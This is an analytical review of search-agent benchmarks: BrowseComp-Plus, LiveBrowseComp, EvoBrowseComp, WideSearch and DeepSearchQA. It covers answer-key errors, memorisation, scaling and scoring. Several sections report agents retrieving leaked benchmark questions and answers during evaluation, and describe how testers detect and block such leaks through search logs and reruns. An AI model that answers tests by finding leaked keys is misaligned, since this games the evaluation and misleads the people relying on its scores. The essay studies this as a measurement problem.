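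To test the evidence, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that the students had marked as evidence. It scored 93.5%, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. The students reviewed the remaining failures and found that the documents supported the key in each case. This is good evidence that a reader can get from the documents to the key, but it doesn't test whether other answers could also be correct, because the model saw only documents selected to support the key.

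Researchers can also use the labelled evidence to find out why an agent failed. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on all 830 questions with the same tools and retriever. Scores ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. They classed a failure as a failure to find the evidence if none of the agent's searches had returned a gold document. In the remaining failures, the agent had found the evidence but still answered wrongly or not at all.

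For five of the six agents, slightly more than half to almost two-thirds of failures occurred because the agent never found a gold document. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with a gold document in hand in 52% of its failures. It scored 69.2%, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro at 68.6%, although a larger share of DeepSeek's failures came from never finding the evidence. A developer would want to improve DeepSeek's search queries and Kimi's reading or verification, but couldn't tell this from the overall scores. Searching more did not help much. The median number of searches per question was 33 for gpt-oss-120b and only 14 for GLM 5.1.

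A live-web test can't provide this breakdown, because nobody has labelled the pages of the web. A frozen corpus also lets researchers delete evidence and see whether an agent still answers correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with the documents from BrowseComp-Plus.

### Ten faulty questions out of 200

BrowseComp-Plus lacked a search for rival answers, which came later as a by-product of FineVerify, a method by Zhao and colleagues for improving agents. The agent first produces several candidate answers. A model splits the question into its separate requirements and, for each candidate, labels each requirement "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The agent then returns the candidate with the most supported requirements.

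Zhao and colleagues used these labels to audit a random sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. First, they looked for cases in which the model's answer matched the key but at least one requirement was contradicted or not found, which may mean that something is wrong with the question. Second, they had the model keep producing and checking candidates after one had passed, and looked for questions with several fully supported answers. People then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed ten errors.

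One of the ten questions is about an article on a 1980s animated film. The article's author supposedly once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture award. The key is *The Little Mermaid*, but the author and the medallist are two people with the same name. The students had caught the same mistake in the question about the actor. An agent that carelessly matches the names will get this question right, but checking who received the medal would give it a reason to reject the correct film. Another question asks which team an e-sports player had previously belonged to. The key was Jin Air Green Wings, but he had also played for other teams, so Zhao and colleagues changed the key to accept any of three.

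Ten out of 200 is 5%, which would mean about 40 faulty questions among all 830. The true number is probably higher, since people reviewed only the cases that the model had flagged. The first check misses questions where no attempt gives the official answer. The second can confirm a rival answer only if the evidence for it is in the frozen corpus, which Chen and colleagues had filled with evidence for the official answers. In a small sample, Zhao and colleagues also disagreed with about 4% of the model's labels. In some cases, the model had wrongly labelled a requirement as supported, which can hide a faulty question.

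Faulty questions matter more now than in 2025, when the best score was 70% and a 5% error rate among the questions made little difference. In November 2026, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) reported in *CORE* that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on the 830 questions. That leaves 42 wrong answers, about the likely number of faulty questions. The two sets don't necessarily match, since an agent can give the official answer to a faulty question, as the *Little Mermaid* case shows. But a rise from 95% to 98% could now come from agents getting better at guessing the key's mistakes, and only a manual review of the answers would reveal this.

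### Larger collections

The collection of 100,195 documents is tiny compared with the web, and each document was included because of one of the questions. Chen and colleagues tested whether size mattered by adding pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, bringing the total to 9.8 million documents. That is nearly a hundred times the original size, though they describe it as roughly ten times. They concluded that the larger collection did not change the ranking of retrievers and agents.

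The test on the larger collection was weak because it included only two models, both of which scored around 10% at best and averaged fewer than two searches per question. The better retriever's advantage also shrank. With Qwen3-32B as the model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B led BM25 by 10.4% to 3.5% on the original collection but only 7.1% to 5.4% on the larger one.

Some search methods also depend on the collection being small. One recent kind of agent explores the files with ordinary command-line tools instead of a search engine. This works on 100,000 documents, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that it has problems as collections grow. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) compares such agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus enlarged to a million documents, and allows up to 90 minutes per question because scanning all the files is slow.

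Vuong and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, tested stronger agents on much larger collections. They compared three scaffolds, including their own, CORE, which shows the model short snippets instead of long passages. All three searched the same index of passages. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Collection | Questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
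|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 documents | 830 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia, 6 million articles | 232 | 30.2% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix, 553 million documents | 57 | 50.9% | 56.1% | 68.4% |

The table shows that the same agent can score 95% in one frozen collection and 51% in another, so a high score on BrowseComp-Plus does not mean that finding obscure facts in a fixed set of documents is a solved problem. The differences between rows should not be attributed to collection size, because each row has its own set of questions and all three scaffolds did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, a collection about ninety times smaller.

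The scaffolds are also further apart on the larger collections, where no score is close to 100%. With a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenResearcher beat Tongyi DeepResearch by three points on BrowseComp-Plus but lost to it by more than ten on ClimbMix. With 57 questions, ten points is about six questions, so this reversal could be luck. It is still a reason not to assume that results from the small collection carry over to larger ones.

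The question sets are small because it is hard to move a question to a collection that was not built for it. ClimbMix is a body of web text that the chip maker NVIDIA assembled for training language models. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, whose earlier version supplied the 57 questions, accept a question only if ClimbMix contains evidence for every clue. Even half a billion documents may lack a detail such as someone's month of birth. Their latest version includes 80 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, and they changed more than half of those, usually by rewording a clue, narrowing the question or removing a condition. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions with search and 52.5% without it.

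A larger collection also makes it harder to tell whether an agent
failed to find the evidence or found it and still answered wrongly. CORE with GPT-5.4 answered 68.4% of the ClimbMix questions but retrieved only 20.4% of the documents labelled as relevant, because many documents repeat the same facts and an agent needs only one copy. Nobody can label every useful page among 553 million, so an agent may well find good evidence that the labels don't include.

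### Saved pages and the live web

FutureSearch had a different reason to freeze its pages for Deep Research Bench. Many of the figures and lists it asks for can change from month to month, whereas the answers in BrowseComp are mostly fixed facts, such as the name of a 1990s television series. With the saved pages, FutureSearch can test a model from 2026 against an answer key from 2025.

That makes it unlike a live-web benchmark, although Allabadi and colleagues describe its original 89 tasks as live web tasks. Bosse and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents did about as well with the saved pages as with the live web. But they compared overall performance, and agents could do better on some tasks and worse on others without changing the average. The result also may not hold for newer models. They may run searches that nobody had tried when FutureSearch saved the pages, and the pages they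 need may not be in the store.

BrowseComp-Plus is public, so Zhao and colleagues could audit it and Vuong and colleagues could test a new scaffold on exactly the same documents. However, its questions and answers could end up in training data. FutureSearch's private tasks are safer from that, but outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults that Zhao and colleagues found. Other frozen collections include DeepResearchGym, which *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) describes as a reproducible sandbox.

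A frozen corpus is the right place for a developer to test whether a new retriever or scaffold is better than the old one. Both versions search the same documents, the test needs no paid search service, and the developer may be able to tell from the labels why one version did better. OpenRouter's results suggest that on the live web, which version does better could depend on the search provider.

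A score on a frozen collection leaves out a lot about how well an agent will do on the web today. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed collections don't capture how varied and changeable the open web is. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent never has to deal with a page that won't load, an interactive map or an article corrected last week, because Chen and colleagues could only include pages that their program had managed to download. The collection also always contains enough evidence to support the key, so an agent can sensibly assume the answer is there and keep looking until it finds it. On a real research question, the evidence may not exist, and a good researcher eventually has to say so.

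## LiveBrowseComp and the leakage studies: when the answer is already known or already online

An agent can answer a BrowseComp question correctly without doing the research, either from memory or by finding the test itself online (search-time contamination). Memory can help even when the agent searches a frozen corpus, because the knowledge is already in the model. Search-time contamination depends on which pages the agent can reach, so it is mainly a problem on the live web. Researchers measure the two problems differently, and most remedies address only one.

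### Answering with search switched off

In a closed-book test, a model must answer from memory, without search tools. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, reports closed-book tests of six models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Each model attempted every question four times, and its score, called pass@4, is the share of questions it answered correctly at least once.

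On BrowseComp, pass@4 without search ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. ChatGPT had failed all the questions a year earlier, so models can now answer many of them from memory that it could not answer then. On BrowseComp-ZH, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%.

Pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds, so it overstates how reliably a model answers from memory. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score of 44.5% could correspond to an average accuracy as low as about 11%, if it answered each of those questions correctly only once in four attempts. That score should be compared with the model's pass@4 with search, which was 73.0%. Its 60.4% with search is an average over single attempts, as BrowseComp scores usually are, so dividing 44.5 by 60.4 does not show that memory supplied three-quarters of the score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a similar pass@4 with search,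 69.8%, but search added 49.4 points to its closed-book score of 20.4%, compared with 28.5 points for MiniMax.

A model can give a correct closed-book answer without having seen the benchmark. For example, one that has read enough television guides and actors' biographies may be able to name a short-lived series from the 1990s. *LiveBrowseComp* is mostly concerned with this kind of knowledge. Developers can't remove it by deleting copies of the benchmark from the training data, and it grows as models learn more.

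### Searching a collection without the evidence

The same researchers then tested agents that could search but couldn't find support for the correct answer. They deleted every document labelled as evidence or gold from BrowseComp-Plus and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. All six agents did worse than with no search at all. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

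*LiveBrowseComp* presents this as a sign that agents depend on memory. It argues that they think of an answer first and search mainly to confirm it, so they don't know what to do when they find no confirmation. A simpler explanation is that the remaining documents mislead them. An agent that would have named the right television series from memory might read several pages about other short-lived series and choose one of those. If agents firmly trusted their memory, they would have ignored the useless results and scored close to their closed-book level.

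The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that remembered the right series, found no support for it and declined to name it would have followed its instructions and scored zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models had a different search prompt and scored lowest, at 2.3% and 2.8%. But the published scores don't distinguish between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

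A cleaner test would use the same instructions in both conditions and record the agent's best guess before its first search. It would also include a version in which all the remaining documents are plainly unrelated to the question. If agents kept their correct guesses in that version but lost them when the documents were misleading, the misleading documents would be the cause. The current experiment shows that bad search results can displace a correct answer, but it reveals little about how much agents rely on memory when the evidence is available. It is also debatable whether an agent should stick to an answer it can't confirm, since many users would rather hear that it found no support.

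The search logs are more direct evidence. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of all queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. However, guessing and checking is a normal way to do research. For example, someone who suspects a particular series will look up its cast. Some of these queries may also contain deductions from the clues rather than remembered facts.

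The agents often failed to use good evidence they had retrieved. The researchers counted a supporting document as used if its content appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, GLM-5.1 used 24.7% of the supporting documents it retrieved, and DeepSeek v3.2, the best of the four models reported, used 32.2%. The three-round limit misses documents that an agent came back to later. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that many agents failed even after retrieving a gold document.

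### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They started from six constantly updated databases, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They left out the best-known events, which models may learn about quickly, and any question whose answer was likely to change within the 90 days.

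One question asks for the title of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The clues are the film's theme of diaspora and the origins of its two production companies' names. Other questions ask for older facts. In one, a software flaw disclosed in 2026 is a clue to an earlier flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year 2020. An agent might guess the year, or find the older flaw without the recent clue.

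Each question then went through three checks, with three people working independently on each check and a fourth resolving disagreements:

1. For correctness, they followed the evidence from clue to answer. They also had four models attempt the question eight times each, and checked by hand whether any other answer that came up would fit all the clues.
2. For difficulty, they tried to solve the question by searching, and dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.
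3. For freshness, they looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found replacements for all of them.

Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the average over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. The same 11 models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops calculated from its results table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points.

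The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of human searchers solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of those from BrowseComp, in similar amounts of time. That makes it more plausible that agents did worse because they couldn't use their memory. If so, one would expect the models that remembered most to lose most, but the figures for the six models with published closed-book scores hardly show this:

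| Model | Closed-book (pass@4) | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many questions correctly as GLM 5.1 in the closed-book test, but its score dropped slightly less. Memory may still matter in ways that a closed-book test misses, for example by suggesting good names to search for. Some of the drop could also come from search engines' poor coverage of obscure pages from the last few weeks. All the agents used a single search service, which *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges as a limitation.

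The claim that older rankings no longer predict performance is weaker still. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores gives about 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

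DeepSeek v3.2's scores on the older benchmarks may not be comparable with its *LiveBrowseComp* score. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of recent facts, gives the same figures for the model, 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and took them from developers' own reports. If *LiveBrowseComp* did the same, the model's old and new scores come from different set-ups, which could explain its unusually small drop.

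### How quickly fresh questions age

Facts that were new in early 2026 will be in the training data of later models. The LiveBrowseComp questions are also on Hugging Face, where a search agent or a company collecting training data could find them. The closed-book result of "below 2%" applies only to the models of spring 2026, so each new generation of models needs its own closed-book test.

EvoBrowseComp has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with answers based on information that appeared after 1 January 2026. Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them in June 2026. The model correctly answered 46.2% of the English questions with search and 9.0% without. It correctly answered 14.0% of the Chinese questions without search. The scores without search might suggest that the model had already learned a good deal about 2026.

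Recent knowledge probably doesn't explain most of Opus 4.8's closed-book score, which is only 3 to 5 points higher than Opus 4.6's. Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 6.0% of the English questions and 8.8% of the Chinese ones, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that its public web data ended in May 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, scored 6.3% and 10.3%. These models presumably guessed some answers or worked them out from the older clues in the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have had an advantage, since the agents that wrote the questions ran on it. A closed-book test of ageing therefore needs a comparison with a model whose training ended before the facts appeared.

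Low scores on fresh questions can also come from the test conditions. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at the maximum setting, where it exceeded that limit on 75.5% of them. Its memory was the same in both runs, so memorized answers don't explain the difference.

### When the search returns the test

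Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to study such leaks systematically, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks, and checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face. The agents did so for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam.

They then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Differences in difficulty can't explain the fall, because the questions were the same in both runs. The effect on the whole benchmark is much smaller. Only 3.4% of questions were affected, so if the 15% means percentage points, the overall score would fall by about half a point.

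Searching one site for copies misses leaks elsewhere. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the makers of EvoBrowseComp) published a broader study of six medical benchmarks, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose search logs they could inspect, and distinguished three kinds of leakage.

"Metadata leakage" means that the search results include a web address associated with benchmarks or exam questions. A program detects it by comparing addresses with a list of patterns. "Question-context leakage" means that the agent opens a page containing the wording of the question, or the passage behind it, but not the answer. A program detects it by measuring the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, relative to the length of the question. "Explicit answer leakage" means that the page contains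 both the question and its answer. A judge model decides whether it does.

On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, people confirmed 37 of the 39 answer leaks that the judge model had flagged, for a precision of 95%. On part of a smaller benchmark, Medbullets, the judge's precision was 100% and its recall 83%, but those figures are based on at most a dozen leaks. The researchers report no such check for metadata leakage, and the patterns used to detect it look far too broad. They include the words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could count as a leak.

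The number of questions with a leaked answer varied widely. This table combines all the questions for which the agent found the answer, whether or not other kinds of leakage also occurred:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% |
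| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% |

An agent that finds the leaked answer usually gets the question right. Wang and colleagues say that accuracy then exceeds 95% however hard the task is, but on MedXpertQA the agent still got 6 of 23 wrong. They suggest that one reason a leaked answer can fail to help at first is that websites may list the answer options in a different order, so an agent that copies the letter chooses the wrong option.

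### Are the leaked questions equally hard?

The headline finding is that leakage inflates scores by up to 4% on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on the questions without metadata leakage, 20.8%. But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without the leaks, they added only two points to its overall score. The rest of the difference must come from milder kinds of leakage or from differences between the questions.

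Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without leakage are equally difficult, but their own MedQA results give reason to doubt this. The agent scored 88.0% on questions with metadata leakage and 92.8% on those without. Seeing the address of an exam website is unlikely to have made the agent less accurate. More probably, harder questions led to longer searches, which gave the agent more chances to come across such an address. If leaked questions tend to be harder, comparing the two groups will underestimate how much leakage helps.

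On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the agent scored higher with metadata leakage (21 of 72 questions correct) than without it (16 of 77), but the difference could easily be chance. Neither comparison shows what the agent would have scored on the same questions without the leak. Han and colleagues used a better test: they blocked the leaked pages and ran the affected questions again.

A high leakage rate can also have little effect on the score. Wang and colleagues ran Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited a page containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, because the model already knew nearly all the answers. Leakage affects scores most when the model doesn't already know the answers.

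BrowseComp has also leaked. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, answered 11 of the 1,266 questions with the help of benchmark material.

### Private answers, blocked sites, fresh questions and search logs

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on it, intentionally or not. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five routes to contamination. A model may still have been trained on the public sources used to write the questions, on the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or on many questions of the same type. An agent may also find the answer during the test. FutureSearch's private tasks, for example, ask for publicly available figures, so a model could have learned some of them in training without seeing the tasks.

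Blocking websites is an easy and direct way to reduce search-time contamination, but it's difficult to know what to block. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that later pages contained leaks. But the limit would also have removed useful new sources, and Perplexity's records of publication dates are incomplete. Blocking every address that matches the medical study's patterns would exclude all of GitHub and many legitimate medical pages.

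It is sometimes unclear whether a page is a leak. The search agent Valyu, which draws on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues counted leaks in 65 or 78 (their paper gives both figures). If the agent found the article behind the question, it did what a good researcher would do, and that counts as cheating only if the benchmark is supposed to test reasoning without the source.

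A frozen corpus avoids this problem, but models can still answer from memory. LiveBrowseComp reports an average closed-book score of 26.1% on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a frozen corpus.

Fresh questions address the problem of agents answering from memory, and several teams now produce them regularly. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) uses recent news, and *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds questions automatically from changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *LiveSearch* (2026) instead refreshes the reference answers to financial questions from professional databases, so an agent that gives last quarter's figure from memory will be wrong.

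LiveBrowseComp's checks need so many people that its makers concede it is difficult to scale. Generating questions automatically is easier to repeat but lets more mistakes through. When people reviewed 400 EvoBrowseComp questions, 87.8% passed every check. EvoBrowseComp's makers plan to replace questions once a year, dropping those that most leading models can answer without search but keeping any that only one or two models remember.

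New questions also make it harder to measure progress. If one agent scores 45% on this year's questions and another scored 40% on last year's, the difference may come from the questions. Testing both agents on the new set would solve that, if the older agent is still available. But the newer agent's model may have been trained on some of the facts that the older agent has to search for.

Of these remedies, only inspecting the search logs can show what happened on a particular question. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined it with blocking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged possible leaks, people reviewed those, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. The method can miss leaks, since Anthropic found the 11 BrowseComp cases only after it improved its detection.

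How a tester handles a confirmed leak also affects the score. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 BrowseComp questions. The agent still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. Rerunning the questions is fairer to the agent, which might have found the answers without the leak.

Outsiders often can't make such checks because commercial research agents typically show the pages they visited but not their full search logs, so outsiders depend on what the tester publishes. Angulo and colleagues had two people review system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluations for this information. Of 21 documents about systems that could have found answers during a test, only one fully described the precautions against this, and only 38% described them at least partly. The exact rates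 are uncertain because the two reviewers often disagreed on this item.

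## WideSearch and DeepSearchQA: answers that are lists and tables

A BrowseComp question has one answer, so an agent can stop searching once it has found and confirmed it. Many research tasks have no such stopping point because they call for a complete list. A job seeker may want every suitable vacancy, and a financial analyst may want every company in a sector above a certain revenue. Benchmarks built on such tasks test how much an agent covers and whether it stops at the right point, and a grader can still check the answer item by item. But someone must first find every item, or the grader can't fairly penalise an agent for missing one.

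### Compiling the tables for WideSearch

ByteDance released WideSearch in August 2025. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task gives the agent a question and column headings, and the agent has to find the rows and fill in the cells from the live web. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. Its answer key has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Answer keys average 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese ones.

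*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from real user queries, which annotators rewrote to remove ambiguities. For each question, an annotator then searched exhaustively and compiled the answer table. The team dropped any question that a model could answer completely from memory, and any that took the annotator less than 10 minutes or fewer than 10 web pages. They then ran a commercial agent on each remaining question and had both a program and human experts grade its table. If the two grades were less than 95% similar, they revised the question or its answer key. In a separate study of 100 questions, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per question.

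The last check is better at finding faults in the scoring than gaps in the keys. If the compiler missed a concert that the agent found, a program and a person who both relied on the key would agree that the extra row was wrong. Cross-checking between compilers is more likely to catch such omissions. Wong and colleagues say that several annotators did repeated rounds of cross-checking, but their step-by-step description assigns each question to one annotator.

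### Scoring a table

An answer scores zero if it isn't a valid table with the right columns. Otherwise, a judge model matches the entries that identify each row, such as the concert dates, so that a program can pair the agent's rows with those in the key. The program then compares the cells. Tour names must match exactly, while a judge model decides on venues, so Sydney's "Acer Arena" should also pass under its later name, Qudos Bank Arena. On 200 answers, the grades matched human experts' grades 98% of the time. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains teams of agents for such tasks, uses the same grading program and judge model, so its scores are easier to compare with the original ones.

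WideSearch reports three scores. The success rate is the share of tables that match the key completely. Row F1 treats each row as one item, and item F1 treats each cell as one. An example on OpenRouter's *WideSearch* results page shows how much these scores can differ. The task is to list all abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in a table with five columns, including Saturday opening hours. The key has six clinics. The agent found three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

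- **Items:** The agent filled in 15 cells, of which 14 were correct, and the key has 30. Precision is 14/15, recall is 14/30 and F1 is 62%.
- **Rows:** Two of the agent's three rows were fully correct, out of six in the key. F1 is 44%.
- **Whole table:** The agent failed.

Item F1 can overstate an agent's performance because some cells are much easier to fill in than others. For example, an agent that knows the date of a Taylor Swift concert can usually fill in the tour name without another search, since each tour covers dozens of rows.

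The success rate is extremely strict. If an agent gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-cell table without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a 2,000-cell table 14% of the time. Errors in the answer keys add up in the same way. If one cell in a thousand in the keys were wrong, even a perfect agent would fail most of the 1,000-cell tables. Without an independent audit of the keys, readers can't assume that a 100% success rate is achievable.

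### From 5% to 22% complete tables

The best system in the original tests completed 5.1% of the tables. OpenRouter's runs from August 2026 reached 22%:

| Who filled in the tables | Complete tables | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, single agent (2025) | 4.5% | 52.6% |
| o3, several agents (2025) | 5.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| People working alone (2025) | 20.0% | 82.4% |
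| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 21.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 22.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 20.2% | 68.2% |

The best models now do about as well as a person working alone, and take minutes rather than hours. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from ten people who each did two tasks, so a score of 20% represents four of 20 tables. The 2026 models also worked only from search excerpts, as in OpenRouter's BrowseComp runs.

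Claude Opus 5 completed almost as many tables as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored 16 points lower on item F1, so it must have done much worse on the tables that neither model completed. It may have returned shorter tables, or tables that the program couldn't read and therefore scored as zero, and the averages don't distinguish between these very different weaknesses.

In 2025, agents mostly failed by leaving items out. Wong and colleagues found that recall was lower than precision in every part of the benchmark. The single o3 agent opened about six web pages per task, while people used 44. More attempts helped with individual facts but much less with whole tables. When the team ran the Kimi K2 model 128 times on each task and kept its best result, item F1 was close to 80%, but the model completed fewer than 20% of the tables.

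In 2026, more searching raised GPT-5.6 Sol's item F1 only slightly, from 79.8% with one search turn to 84.0% with 25. With the same search provider, its BrowseComp score rose from 46.3% to 82.4%. Perhaps one search often returns a page that contains most of the list. The model may also have remembered many of the cells. Wong and colleagues removed only questions that a model could answer completely from memory, so they would have kept the concert question even if a model knew 500 of the 533 concerts. They also offer all the answer tables for download, so later models may have trained on them.

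### DeepSearchQA: shorter lists and named sources

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 questions from Google in 17 fields. The benchmark focuses on lists, though some questions have a single answer. One question asks for all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The difficulty lies in applying the conditions to the right data and returning every country that qualifies, since there is no table to fill in.

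The question's author supplied the original key. Three reviewers then researched the answer without seeing the key. If their results differed from it, the team decided whether the key was wrong, a reviewer had made a mistake or the question was ambiguous. The team dropped ambiguous questions. This process tests completeness more directly than comparing two grades of the same answer, because a reviewer can find an item that the author missed.

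A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the answer contains each item in the key and lists any "excessive answers" that are not in the key. The benchmark uses these judgments to calculate an F1 score for each question, then averages the scores. It also puts each answer into one of four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct (some items missing), or correct with extra items.

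Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent came first in the original tests, with an average F1 of 81.9%. It was fully correct on 66.1% of questions and fully incorrect on 10.0%. On 10.3% it found every correct item but added extra ones, and on the remaining 13.7% or so it found only part of the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was close behind, with an average F1 of 79.0% and fully correct answers on 65.2% of questions. The paper says that Kaggle evaluated the systems independently, but Kaggle belongs to Google and some of the paper's authors work there.

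It is hard to judge an agent's decision to stop from its answer alone. For example, one question about airport punctuality required a government spreadsheet. GPT-5 Pro found the file, reported that it couldn't open it and stopped. The Gemini agent also found the spreadsheet, but it continued with other sources and got part of the answer. DeepSearchQA gives credit only for the items, so GPT-5 Pro got none for its honest report.

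By June 2026, the comparison site LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 and Kimi K2.6 at 0.830, both reported by their developers. Such scores are comparable only if they use the same measure. The Gemini agent's F1 was 16 points higher than its share of fully correct answers, so an F1 of 0.93 and a strict score of 0.83 could describe equally good agents. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* applies the strict rule, counting a response as correct only if it has every item and no extras.

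### When the "errors" are correct

Suppose a key has 10 items and an agent returns 12, of which 8 match. Its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. Now suppose two of the four unmatched items are correct and should have been in the key. The corrected key has 12 items, and the agent found 10 of them, so precision, recall and F1 all rise to 10/12, or 0.83.

The correction affects other agents too:

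| What the agent returned | F1 with the original key | F1 with the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| 12 items, of which 10 are true | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Exactly the 10 items in the original key | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| All 12 true items and nothing else | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With the original key, the agent that repeated the compiler's omissions scores higher than the one with the complete list. A strict score is worse, because it passes the incomplete list and fails the complete one. DeepSearchQA would class the complete list as "correct with extraneous answers". Gupta and colleagues interpret this category as hedging, where an agent adds doubtful items in the hope that some are right. Without checking the extra items, a grader can't tell a hedging agent from one that searched better than the compiler.

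These omissions matter more as agents improve. An agent that finds only half of the items in the key is unlikely to find many that the compiler missed. If an agent finds nearly every item in the key, a large share of its apparent errors may be correct items that the key omits.

### Who can certify that a list is complete?

Completeness is easy to check when the candidates form a known, finite set. For example, a reviewer can go through all 50 US states to find which had a road fatality rate below a certain level. The World Bank question works the same way. Nearly all the sample questions in the DeepSearchQA paper name a source or dataset, which is a large part of why their keys are believable.

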